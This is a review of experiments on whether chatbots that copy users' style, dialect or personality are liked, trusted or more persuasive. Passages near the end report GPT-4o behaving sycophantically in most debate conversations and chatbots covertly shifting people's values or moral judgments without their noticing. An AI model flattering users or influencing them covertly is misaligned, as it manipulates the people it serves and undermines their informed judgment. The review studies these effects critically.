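The communication researcher Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers that seem human in some way, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, call this idea social response theory. It predicts that matching by a chatbot works about as well as matching by a person. The predicted effect is modest, because deliberate copying by a person probably increases liking by a quarter of a standard deviation at most.

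Experiments on chatbots do not clearly show that people like or trust a chatbot more when it matches their style. In the most direct experiment, people were less satisfied with a chatbot that adapted to their style than with one that didn't. In another, speakers of African American English trusted a language model less when it used their dialect. Neither experiment tested subtle matching of function words on its own, so that kind of matching could still have a small benefit.

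### Early voice agents

*An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) describes an early study, from 2016, in which people liked whichever virtual agent shared their conversational style. In another 2016 study, people found an animated character more likable and reliable when it matched features of their speech.

Hoegen and colleagues then built a voice agent that matched its users automatically. Thirty people talked to the agent for about 18 minutes each, on subjects such as films and a trip to London. For half of them, it compared ten possible replies and favored those closest to the user's own speech in length, repetition and use of personal pronouns. It also matched changes in the user's speed, pitch and volume. These users did not rate the agent as significantly more trustworthy, or the conversation as significantly better, than the other half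 did.

The researchers predicted that matching would matter more to "high consideration" speakers, who tend to pause and hesitate, than to "high involvement" speakers, who talk faster and often overlap with the other person. The trust ratings seemed to support this. High-consideration speakers gave the matching agent 4.56 and the other agent 3.60, while high-involvement speakers gave them 4.30 and 4.36. However, the comparison among high-consideration speakers is between nine people and five, and the difference in how the two kinds of speaker reacted was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

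Matching can make a bad conversation worse. Hoegen and colleagues warn that if a user gets frustrated, the agent will start to sound frustrated too. In *Designing Style Matching Conversational Agents*, Aneja, McDuff and colleagues (2019) add that matching can sound forced if it comes too quickly and confusing if it comes after the user has moved on. They also tested an agent whose animated face copied users' expressions, which made two participants a little uncomfortable.

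Chang and Wang cite a 2021 study by Spillner and Wenig in which users felt less frustrated and found their task less demanding when a chatbot copied their words and sentence structure.

### Chatbots that mix languages

Many multilingual people switch between languages within a conversation or even a sentence, and they seem to like chatbots that do the same. *Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (2025) describes an experiment at Microsoft Research in which users rated chatbots that mixed languages significantly higher for naturalness and conversational ability than chatbots that used only one. One approach that worked well was to use a little of the second language and then adapt to whether the user did too.

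A chatbot that mixes languages has to do so competently for people to enjoy it. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people did a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed it when the chatbot switched languages predictably. They enjoyed the task less and did worse at it when the chatbot switched at random or produced phrases like "la fork", which uses a feminine article even though the Spanish word for fork is masculine.

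These results are only weak evidence that people like being matched, because a chatbot that mixes languages is also more useful. According to *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), earlier research found that multilingual users saw conversational agents as monolingual and limited their own language to what they expected the agent to understand. A chatbot that answers in a mix of languages shows these users that they don't need to limit themselves. They may be responding to evidence that the chatbot understands them, as customers may have done with the waitress who repeated their orders.

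### The "adaptation paradox"

*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) reports the most direct test of style matching by a text chatbot. In a preregistered experiment, 162 American adults each chatted for ten minutes with Kagami, the companion chatbot that Brandt also used to study restrained matching. For half of them, Kagami kept to one style, which its instructions described as "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, a program analyzed the function words in the user's last five messages before each reply and turned the result into an instruction about tone, such as to be casual, friendly and social.

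Brandt and Wang also varied the chatbot's picture. A third of participants saw no picture, a third chose one of seven cartoon animals, and a third described a character for an image model to draw. Combining these three conditions with the two styles made six groups of about 27 people each.

Participants were more satisfied with the fixed chatbot than with the adaptive one, by 0.35 standard deviations, and found it more personal and more human-like. The researchers had predicted that the adaptive chatbot would do better. Trust (p = 0.056), rapport (p = 0.093), engagement and social presence (the feeling of being with someone) did not differ significantly. Participants even rated the fixed chatbot higher for seeming to adapt to the way they talked, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74 for the adaptive one.

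Brandt and Wang call this the adaptation paradox. They suggest that people want a conversational partner with a stable character, so a chatbot whose style keeps shifting seems incoherent even if each shift brings it closer to the user's style. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Brandt and Wang asked participants whether the chatbot's style was consistent, which would have been a useful check, but they do not report how the answers differed between the two styles.

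A simpler explanation is that the chatbot adapted clumsily. Telling a model to be casual is a crude way to match someone's use of articles and prepositions, and the model used, GPT-4.1 nano, is very small and may have overdone it. LSM scores fell during conversations with the fixed chatbot and held steadier with the adaptive one, but the two chatbots' average scores were not significantly different. If the averages were about the same, the adaptive chatbot presumably matched its users less at the start, and participants who rated it as less adaptive may have been right about the first few minutes.

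Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a chatbot that adapts to some other user's messages. Its style would shift just as often but would not match the person it was talking to. If people disliked it as much as they disliked the adaptive chatbot, the shifting probably caused the dislike.

Chance may also partly explain the results. The comparison between styles combines the six groups into two of about 81 people each, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.2. The true difference in satisfaction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.66. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, and none of the differences between styles would be statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

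A comparison between two groups of 27 would reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.8 standard deviations or more, so the experiment can't show whether matching works better with one kind of picture than another. Brandt and Wang conclude that the effects of picture and style were largely separate, but three of their seven tests for a combined effect came fairly close to significance, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.09.

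They recommend that designers let users customize a chatbot openly instead of having it copy them covertly. The evidence for customization is also limited. People who designed their own character reported more rapport than people who chose a ready-made one, but not significantly more than people who saw no picture.

### Friendliness and similar personalities

Friendliness alone can affect satisfaction about as much as Kagami's adaptation did. Derner and colleagues had 312 people use a GPT-4.1 chatbot to find an embassy on a map. The chatbot was warm and encouraging for about half of them and brief and businesslike for the rest. Neither version changed its style to match the user.

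The friendly version scored 101.9 for satisfaction on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for the businesslike one, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Its users were also more likely to pick the right building (76% compared with 62%). But tone may not be the reason, because the friendly version also repeated its directions when people seemed confused. Another 158 people received written directions instead of a chatbot, and they did better than both chatbot groups.

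Satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had helped. Users who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who didn't. People who used chatbots often were more satisfied than other users but less likely to succeed.

These results make the adaptation paradox harder to interpret. If the instruction to match a terse or formal user made Kagami less warm, the loss of warmth could explain the whole difference in satisfaction. Matching could also look better than it is if a chatbot becomes warmer as it adapts to chatty users.

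Similarity in personality might also matter. In *Vibe Check* (2025), 150 people used chatbots with one of three personality designs. Those whose personality was closer to their chatbot's tended to trust it more and rate it higher on five other measures. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to a similar or dissimilar chatbot. Once they allowed for other factors, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust.

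### Dialect and slang

A chatbot that copies how a minority group speaks may seem to be mocking the group. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues studied this in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) with 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who used queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about them, such as what color a woman's watch was. A simulated language model offered help in standard American English for one video and in the participant's dialect or slang for the other.

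Participants chose whether to use the model's answer without seeing it, so they could base their choice only on the model's language. GPT-4 had written the offers of help in advance, and the researchers kept only phrases that at least four out of five checkers recognized as the right dialect or slang. The table shows which version did better on each measure, and by how many standard deviations.

| | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
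|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference |
| Trusted more | Standard English (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Were more satisfied with | Standard English (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Found less frustrating | Standard English (0.21) | Standard English (0.25) |
| Felt more social presence from | No significant difference | Slang (0.23) |
| Accepted more answers from | Standard English (0.12) | No significant difference |

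Few participants said they were offended. The researchers judged that 1.4% of comments from African American English speakers and 5.3% of those from queer slang speakers called the language disrespectful. One participant disliked "the idea of AI using such language", especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Another 3.4% of comments from African American English speakers called the dialect unnatural, and 7% of those from queer slang speakers called the slang exaggerated.

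African American English speakers more often gave practical reasons for preferring standard English. In about 16% of their comments, they said it was easy to understand, and in 12% they mentioned its formality. Some people enjoyed hearing their own way of speaking. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!", and 32% of comments from queer slang speakers were positive about the slang. As a group, though, queer slang speakers did not prefer it, which suggests that people can find a chatbot fun without wanting to use it for the task.

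Participants in the experiment didn't write any messages for the model to match, so it used a dialect associated with their group rather than each person's own style. Basoah and colleagues also based their comparisons only on people who recognized the dialect or slang, which excluded nearly a fifth of participants. The results therefore apply to a style that users notice and provide little evidence about subtler matching.

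Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, found a similar preference for standard English among only 12 students who regularly spoke African American English. The students rated conversations in which the chatbot used light, medium or heavy dialect, or none. Standard English scored best on every measure of how they felt about the chatbot, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Ratings generally fell as the dialect got heavier.

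With speech, by contrast, eight raters preferred a chatbot with an African American voice to one with a standard American voice, and they liked it most when its wording stayed in standard English. But in both studies, Finch and colleagues translated only the chatbot's lines into dialect. The raters were therefore judging a chatbot that used African American English with someone who didn't, which might also seem odd if a person did it.

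Poor imitation probably explains some of the dislike. Finch and colleagues' heaviest dialect relied on respelling words to imitate pronunciation, on average more than three times per reply. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), native speakers judged replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to messages in several varieties of English. Replies were especially prone to stereotyping when the researchers told the models to imitate the user's style. Newer models may imitate users better.

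However, even a good imitation might be unwelcome. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several English dialects compared replies written as a user might write them with replies written for an assistant. They often commented that the dialect was natural for a user but too informal for an assistant. They seem to expect a chatbot to sound professional, as they might expect a doctor to understand their slang but not use it.

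### When matching helps and when it backfires

People seem happiest with a matching style when they have some control over it. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) draws on diaries, interviews and 75 chat transcripts from 24 people who regularly used AI systems for emotional support. In transcripts from ten of them, the chatbot picked up styles, words or names that the person liked, such as "mate" or "brother". When one user opened a message with "lol" in brackets, the reply opened with "LOL" in brackets. Another user asked for shorter replies, got a seven-word reply and thanked the chatbot.

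Seventeen of the 24 users said that learning to shape the chatbot's replies helped them come to trust it. One said they had "trained it to respond how I want it to respond". But the chatbots also praised, reassured and agreed with these users, so we can't attribute their trust to style alone. The study also included only weekly users, so it probably left out people who found such chatbots off-putting.

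Even some of these enthusiasts noticed when the style didn't fit. One said that when ChatGPT tried to be informal, it felt like "your dad trying to use Gen Z slang". The chatbots copied slang more readily than length. Their messages averaged 266 words, compared with 38 for the users' messages, and some users complained that the replies were too long. Many people might benefit more from a chatbot that matched the length of their messages than from one that matched their slang.

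Volpato and colleagues warn that customizing a chatbot may make it feel familiar, and that people can mistake that familiarity for trust without considering whether the chatbot deserves it. This could happen even when users choose the style themselves.

Matching that people notice is therefore risky. It can please them when they asked for it or when it makes the chatbot easier to use, as with mixed languages. It tends to backfire when the imitation is poor, when the chatbot seems to be guessing at someone's identity, or when the style doesn't suit the task.

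Subtle matching is less likely to offend, but it may also have no effect. Nobody seems to have shown that people like a text chatbot more when only its use of function words moves closer to theirs. However, studies of adaptive chatbots have been too small to reliably detect a benefit as slight as the one seen when a person does the matching.

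## Whether matching makes a chatbot more persuasive

There is no good evidence that people change their minds more when a chatbot matches their style. Direct tests are rare. Two of them, both in student theses, found no benefit, and one had only 20 participants. Much larger experiments on related factors, such as flattery and giving the model facts about the user, suggest that a chatbot's arguments matter more than its manner. These experiments did not isolate style matching, so a modest effect remains possible.

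### Two direct tests

*Large-scale Linguistic Mimicry* (2024), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, tested whether GPT-4's arguments work better when they sound like the person reading them. It reports that GPT-4 copied people's style about as well as people copy each other, but that arguments in the reader's style were no more effective than general ones. The university has made only the abstract public, and the abstract omits the number of participants and the smallest difference the experiment could have detected, so it is hard to tell whether the result rules out a modest benefit or only a very large one.

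In *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, McMahon (2026) had 20 people, many of them fellow students, debate with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini. Each person took part in six debates on statements such as "21 should be the legal driving age worldwide". They first rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and wrote at least 30 words to justify the rating. They then argued with the chatbot for up to five minutes and rated their agreement again. The chatbot always took the opposite side. It tried to match the participant's style in three debates and to write differently in the other three.

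The table gives the average results. The first row shows how many points people moved towards the chatbot's position, and the other rows are ratings from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Matching chatbot | Mismatched chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of opinion | 5.67 | 7.20 | 0.970 |
| Trust in the chatbot | 3.08 | 2.79 | 0.218 |
| "I was persuaded" | 2.84 | 2.53 | 0.465 |
| Understood its arguments | 4.00 | 3.16 | 0.028 |
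| Found the conversation mentally demanding | 2.11 | 2.74 | 0.032 |

People's opinions moved slightly more after debating the mismatched chatbot, though they trusted the matching one slightly more and felt slightly more persuaded by it. None of these differences was significant. The mismatched chatbot's effects also varied more. Five people ended up further from its position than they started, compared with one for the matching chatbot. The last two rows might show that matching made the debates easier to follow, but McMahon compared about ten ratings, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

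Twenty people are too few to settle the question, even though each tried both chatbots. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of several points in either direction.

The two chatbots also differed less in style than McMahon intended. Their instructions set target language style matching (LSM) scores of 0.80 and 0.25, but the actual averages were 0.58 and 0.52. They differed much more on a measure of how often they repeated the participant's words, where the matching chatbot scored 0.62 and the mismatched one 0.32. So the experiment mostly tested word repetition and provides hardly any evidence about matching function words.

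The chatbots probably also made different arguments. To make the mismatched chatbot sound natural, McMahon let it play either an analyst who relied on facts or a policy adviser who talked about the effects on society. The matching chatbot had to reuse the participant's words, so it was less free to introduce new arguments. McMahon suggests this made the mismatched chatbot seem more expert. If so, matching style might have helped a little while the matching chatbot's weaker arguments did more harm.

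The experiment also had no chatbot with an ordinary, fixed style, so even a clear difference would not have shown whether matching helped or mismatching hurt. The motionless confederates caused the same problem in the research on copied movements.

### Good writing and matched writing

Matching is easy to confuse with writing well. Shin and Kim (2024), in *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment*, studied American consumers' complaints to a government regulator about banks and other financial firms. They describe "linguistic feature alignment" as a kind of language style matching, but nobody in their experiments copied the reader's style.

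Shin and Kim first ran an AI detector on more than 820,000 complaints. Firms offered money or some other remedy for about 44% of the complaints that were very likely written with AI, compared with about 37% of those very likely written by a person. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 56%, but its regression results imply that 56% is the share that got nothing.) People who used AI may also have had stronger cases, so Shin and Kim then ran two experiments.

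In the first experiment, ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to be clearer, more coherent or more professional, while keeping the content the same. Then 210 people rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.78 for the original complaints and 3.52 for the edited ones.

In the second experiment, 400 people who had worked in finance read the complaints. Shin and Kim told half of them to judge mainly by clarity and the other half mainly by professionalism. The edits helped even when they targeted a quality that the reader had not been told to value. For example, readers who focused on clarity were 0.90 points more willing to compensate someone whose complaint ChatGPT had made more professional.

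Shin and Kim attribute this to ChatGPT improving everything at once. In the first experiment, the complaints it had edited for clarity seemed 1.53 points clearer than the originals, but also 2.23 points more professional. An edited complaint was therefore likely to have whatever quality its reader cared about.

This is good evidence that better writing persuades people, but not that style matching does. If fit with the reader were the cause, the same edit should help more with some readers than with others, and might even put some off. Shin and Kim expected the edits to help with everyone, and that is what happened.

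Their results even suggest that matching could make a chatbot less persuasive. Many users write short, hurried or muddled messages, and a chatbot that copied them closely might lose some of the clarity and polish that made the edited complaints effective. In the heat-pump example, the casual answer is as clear as the formal one, but a chatbot may not always manage this.

### Style that suits the reader's personality

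There is more support for the idea that a message is more persuasive when its style suits the reader's personality. This form of personalisation doesn't copy how the reader writes, but studying it is a way to test whether fit matters at all.

The best-known positive result comes from seven experiments that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2024. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports that people in these experiments rated messages GPT had written for their personality as more persuasive than general ones, especially when the messages were tailored to their extraversion or openness to new experiences. In some cases, people were also willing to pay more for the product. But GPT could change its arguments as well as its style, so the experiments can't show which made the difference.

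Xu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of style and content in three experiments with 618 people in China. In the first, GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages about smartwatches and flu vaccines, for example one for conscientious readers and one for careless ones. The messages worked better with their intended readers in only one of four comparisons. The researchers noticed that the paired messages differed in content as well as style. A message for down-to-earth readers described what a smartwatch could do, while the version for adventurous readers called it a creative extension of their individuality and said little about its functions.

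In the second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to mention the same features in both versions, such as health monitoring and mobile payment. This time, people who scored high on a trait generally favored the message written for that trait more than low scorers did, by 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations in the comparisons that reached significance. A third experiment with other topics found differences of 0.27 to 0.68.

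These effects are larger than the likely effect of copying someone's movements, but they come from an unusually favorable test. Participants read the two versions side by side and said which was more persuasive, which makes differences in style easy to notice. A chatbot user normally sees only one answer. Participants also didn't rate their opinion of the product before and after reading, so the experiments can't show whether the preferred version changed more people's opinions.

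The messages also differed somewhat in content. One vaccine message presented the injection as a responsible way to protect oneself and others, and its counterpart presented it as a quick way to avoid trouble. Both said the vaccine prevents flu, but they gave different reasons for having it. Conscientious readers may simply have found the first reason more convincing.

Some styles appealed to almost everyone. People generally preferred lively wording for a music festival, by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, and caring wording for disaster relief, by about 0.5. So even a quiet person may find the lively festival advertisement more persuasive. If this applies to chatbots, matching the style to the subject could be at least as effective as matching it to the user.

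### Enjoying a conversation without changing one's mind

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a chatbot's manner can change how people feel about a conversation without changing the outcome. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in Britain rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. About three-quarters of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. One version had no assigned position, one argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and one argued that it had gone too far. The rest recorded their views without talking to a chatbot.

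Compared with that last group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model argued for it, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for that. The version without an assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Frantzi and colleagues then used another language model to judge whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic, for instance by agreeing with people or softening its objections until they hardly mattered. People in sycophantic conversations felt better, thought the chatbot agreed with them more, and found it more persuasive. But their opinions did not change detectably more or less than other people's.

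The model's arguments may explain the result better. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it gave evidence in 98% of conversations and responded to the person's own reasons in 85%. When it argued the other side, it did so in 88% and 52%, and it changed the subject more often. People found the versions about equally persuasive even though the effects on their opinions differed, so ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute for measuring opinions. This is another reason for caution about the personality experiments.

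The finding about sycophancy is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not control how sycophantic the model was, and it was sycophantic in about nine out of ten conversations, which leaves only about 40 non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. The effect of sycophancy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.4 points, so it could be as large as the effect of arguing that feminism has gone too far.

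The analysis also appears to measure movement in one fixed direction along the scale. If sycophancy made every version of the model more persuasive, it would push some people towards "too far" and others towards "not far enough", and these effects could cancel out. Measuring how far people moved towards the model's own position would avoid this.

In the second experiment, reported in *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people chatted for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, which combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. Afterwards, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

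Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = 0.07). People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, but gave them slightly more money, a difference of borderline significance.

This would be surprising if trust directly led people to donate. Among all participants, donations were €0.97 higher for each extra point of trust and €0.92 higher for each extra point of perceived competence. Pessimistic chatbots scored 0.22 points lower for trust and 0.37 lower for competence. If the links were causal and nothing else differed, these chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less per person. Perhaps generous people also tend to trust charity workers, or perhaps descriptions of suffering animals raised enough money to make up for the lost trust. In either case, a chatbot that earns more trust by matching its users won't necessarily persuade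 them to donate more.

Genç and colleagues also varied function words by telling the submissive chatbots to use "I" and "me" often, and the authoritative ones to use "we" and "you" instead. In test conversations, the submissive chatbots did say "I" more. The difference in manner had no detectable effect on donations, but participants in a separate check recognized the intended manner only 59% of the time.

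None of the personalities matched the user, so the experiment can't show whether matching works. It also didn't fully separate how the chatbots talked from what they said, since the rational ones quoted statistics while the emotional ones told stories. Still, it suggests that obvious changes in a chatbot's style can have little effect on donations, and style matching is usually a much smaller change.

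### What facts about the user add

The largest experiments on AI persuasion have tested personalisation, usually by giving the model facts about the user. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

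The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the first experiment, they gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written explanation of it. Later they trained models on conversations paired with details such as the participant's age, gender, education and party. Finally, they trained a separate model to predict which replies would persuade a particular person, and used it to choose among several candidates at each turn.

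On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than one point. By comparison, telling the model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that information is the main reason chatbots persuade people. Across their prompts, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in how persuasive the different setups were. The most persuasive models and prompts also tended to be less accurate. The effect of information may also help explain McMahon's result, since the mismatched chatbot's persona relied on facts.

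The number of claims explains less than half of the variation. There is no particular reason to attribute the rest to style, since other differences between the models and prompts could also account for it.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from personalisation. They had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans on either immigration or what teachers should say about politics in class. Some participants read a general message, some read one based on their demographic and political characteristics, and others had a six-turn conversation. Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and the personalised message was not detectably more persuasive than the general one. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so they could have missed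 a benefit as small as the one in the British experiments.

Argyle and colleagues also compared the texts and found that the personalised and general messages were worded differently enough to form separate groups, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments largely overlapped. So personalisation seems to have changed how GPT-4 presented its arguments more than the arguments themselves, and the new presentation didn't make the messages noticeably more persuasive. However, GPT-4 was writing for a type of person described in survey answers, not copying anyone's writing.

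In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, participants debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than human opponents when it knew personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation, but not when it lacked them. This doesn't show that personalisation helped, which would require directly comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details. Both comparisons with humans were also fairly small. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 300 participants for each. With samples of this size, chance can easily make one result just significant and the other just short of it.

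Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 comparisons from seven studies and found that language models were about as persuasive as people, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Only one of the seven, Salvi's, used personalised messages. The average doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because people also adapt their style to each other.

### Why small personalisation effects do not rule out a matching effect

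Style matching is also a way of adapting to the user, but these results don't show whether it adds more or less than half a point. Researchers varied the facts they gave the model, not how closely it matched the user's style. Once a conversation begins, the model can see how the user writes whether or not it knows their age and politics, so if it matches the user's style by default, it does so in both groups.

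Suppose that a chatbot with a fixed style moves opinions by 8 points, that matching the user's style adds 2 points, and that using facts about the user adds 0.4 points. These numbers are invented.

| | Without facts about the user | With facts about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot keeps a fixed style | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Chatbot matches the user | 10.0 | 10.4 |

An experiment on personalisation compares the two columns. If the model matches by default, the researchers see only the bottom row and find a difference of 0.4 points. They would find the same difference whether matching added nothing or 5 points. To measure the effect of matching, they would have to compare the two rows.

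The British experiments provide a little evidence about extra matching. In the first, the personalised models received the participant's written explanation of their opinion, which was also an extra sample of their style. If the models used it to match that style more closely from the start, the small gain from personalisation already includes any benefit. But the other models soon received messages from their own users, so the two groups of models probably differed little in how closely they matched.

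The same experiments offer a better way to bound the size of default matching's effect. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation, so the model generally had nothing from them to match. Conversations were more persuasive than messages by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5.

These gaps include any benefit from matching, along with the benefits of answering objections, giving more information and holding the person's attention for longer. Default matching therefore added at most about 3 or 4 points, unless some feature of conversation made the models less persuasive. It probably added much less, since the other benefits are likely to be substantial. Conversation had no clear advantage over a single message in the American experiments, which also suggests that default matching does little.

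The effect of matching could exceed this limit, because conversation may also have disadvantages. People who argue back have to come up with reasons for their existing opinion, which could strengthen it. If that reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 2 points, matching and the other benefits of conversation would have had to add 5 or 6 points to produce the observed gap.

Another clue comes from the model that chose among candidate replies. Having it pick the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. With models that developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. If closer matching were much more persuasive, the selection model should have learned to favor it. But it could only do so if the candidates differed in how closely they matched, and they may have sounded much alike because they all came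 from the same model, with the same instructions and conversation.

These experiments cover only the matching that chatbots do without special instructions, which appears to be about as much as people do or somewhat more. A developer could make a chatbot match its users more closely, and the experiments don't show how persuasive that chatbot would be.

### From opinions to actions

A style-matching chatbot might also get people to do things without changing their opinions. In experiments where people did the copying, the evidence was stronger for small favors, such as giving to charity, and there was very little evidence on beliefs. So matching might help a chatbot raise donations more than it helps it change opinions.

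Research on what makes AI persuasive has mostly measured opinions, and its findings may not apply to actions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Language models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

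The setups that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, instructing the model to give information about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Combining several techniques increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. With only 15 and 8 setups, though, a moderate correlation is still possible.

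The conversations also changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition at the start, but increased signatures mainly among those who already did. Someone who already agrees with a cause needs encouragement to act more than an argument, and a friendly manner might provide it. So if a study found that matching had no effect in a debate, we would still know little about whether it helps a chatbot collect signatures or sell heat pumps.

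On the other hand, the eight approaches in the second experiment differed by only 7.5 points in the signatures they produced, even though they relied on techniques as different as stirring emotions and planning when to act. None of them was style matching, but a subtle change in wording would probably make even less difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to talk to the chatbot at all. Matching could help indirectly if people who enjoyed a conversation kept it going longer. McMahon's participants took about as many turns per debate with the matching chatbot (3.23 on average) as with the mismatched one (3.18). However, they had to reply at least three times and stop after five minutes, so there was little room for a difference.

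## Whether people notice, and whether unnoticed matching is manipulation

People usually don't notice when someone is copying them, and they are poor judges of what has changed their minds. They are a little better at telling when a chatbot is trying to persuade them. But hidden influence can be weak. In a large field experiment, eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot changed people's opinions far less than one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly.

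### Whether people notice the copying

In Bailenson and Yee's virtual-reality experiment, *Digital chameleons* (2005), participants knew that the speaker was artificial, but most didn't notice that it was repeating their head movements four seconds later. A shorter delay makes copying easier to spot. Hale and Hamilton found that 11 of 36 people noticed when a virtual woman copied them after one second, compared with 1 of 26 when the delay was three seconds. In their second study, which also used a three-second delay, 8 of 48 people noticed, perhaps because each of them met two virtual characters that copied them instead of one.

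Copying can even make a machine seem human. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) gave pairs of people a simplified Turing test, in which each person had to distinguish their partner from a computer by a single kind of movement. When the computer copied them, people did worse than chance, so they must have tended to mistake it for the human.

There is much less evidence about copied style in text. McMahon asked the 20 debaters whether each chatbot had communicated in a similar way to them. They gave the matching chatbot 2.95 out of 5 and the mismatched one 2.42. The difference was not significant, even though the matching chatbot had repeated about twice as much of their wording. The debaters met both chatbots three times under different names, so they had a better chance than most users of noticing the difference. At least one did, and complained that the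 matching chatbot "just repeated the same structure and arguments".

Brandt and Wang did not tell participants whether Kagami was adapting to them, and participants rated the adaptive version as less adaptive than the other version. A chatbot's reply, unlike a nod, stays on the screen, so users could compare it with their own message, but few would count how often each uses articles such as "the".

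Researchers know little about what happens when people do notice, because studies tend to exclude those people. Hale and Hamilton excluded everyone who had detected the copying. This makes sense for studying how unconscious mimicry works, but a chatbot company can't exclude its more observant users. If noticing spoils the effect, the average effect on real users will be smaller than the published one.

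Noticing the matching may not always spoil its effect. Hale and Hamilton describe earlier research in which the direction of the copied movements affected how many people noticed the copying, but not what they thought of the copier. But one user who noticed ChatGPT's slang compared it to an embarrassing father's and did not seem to enjoy it.

### Whether people notice the effect

McMahon's debaters felt more persuaded by the matching chatbot, and could more easily imagine reaching agreement with it, even though the mismatched one changed their opinions more. The differences were small and not statistically significant, so they only weakly suggest that matching makes a chatbot feel more persuasive than it is. If so, people would overestimate the influence of a chatbot that sounds like them, whereas the usual worry is that they underestimate it.

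Debaters who trusted the matching chatbot more tended to change their opinions less (a correlation of −0.52). McMahon suggests they saw it as an honest but weak opponent. With so few people and so many comparisons, the correlation could easily be a coincidence, but it is another reason not to treat trust as a sign of persuasion.

People can also fail to notice that what a chatbot talks about influences them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told not to recommend anything or promote any values. The rest read a fixed list of considerations written by AI.

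People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal goals, such as getting ahead, relative to obligations to others. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but it had mostly disappeared by the next task. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities had shifted.

Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Teng and others, in which a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments did so in five minutes, and the change lasted two weeks. But people found this chatbot about as convincing as one that made neutral conversation. Neither experiment varied how closely the chatbot copied its users, but both suggest that asking users whether a chatbot has influenced them is an unreliable way to find out.

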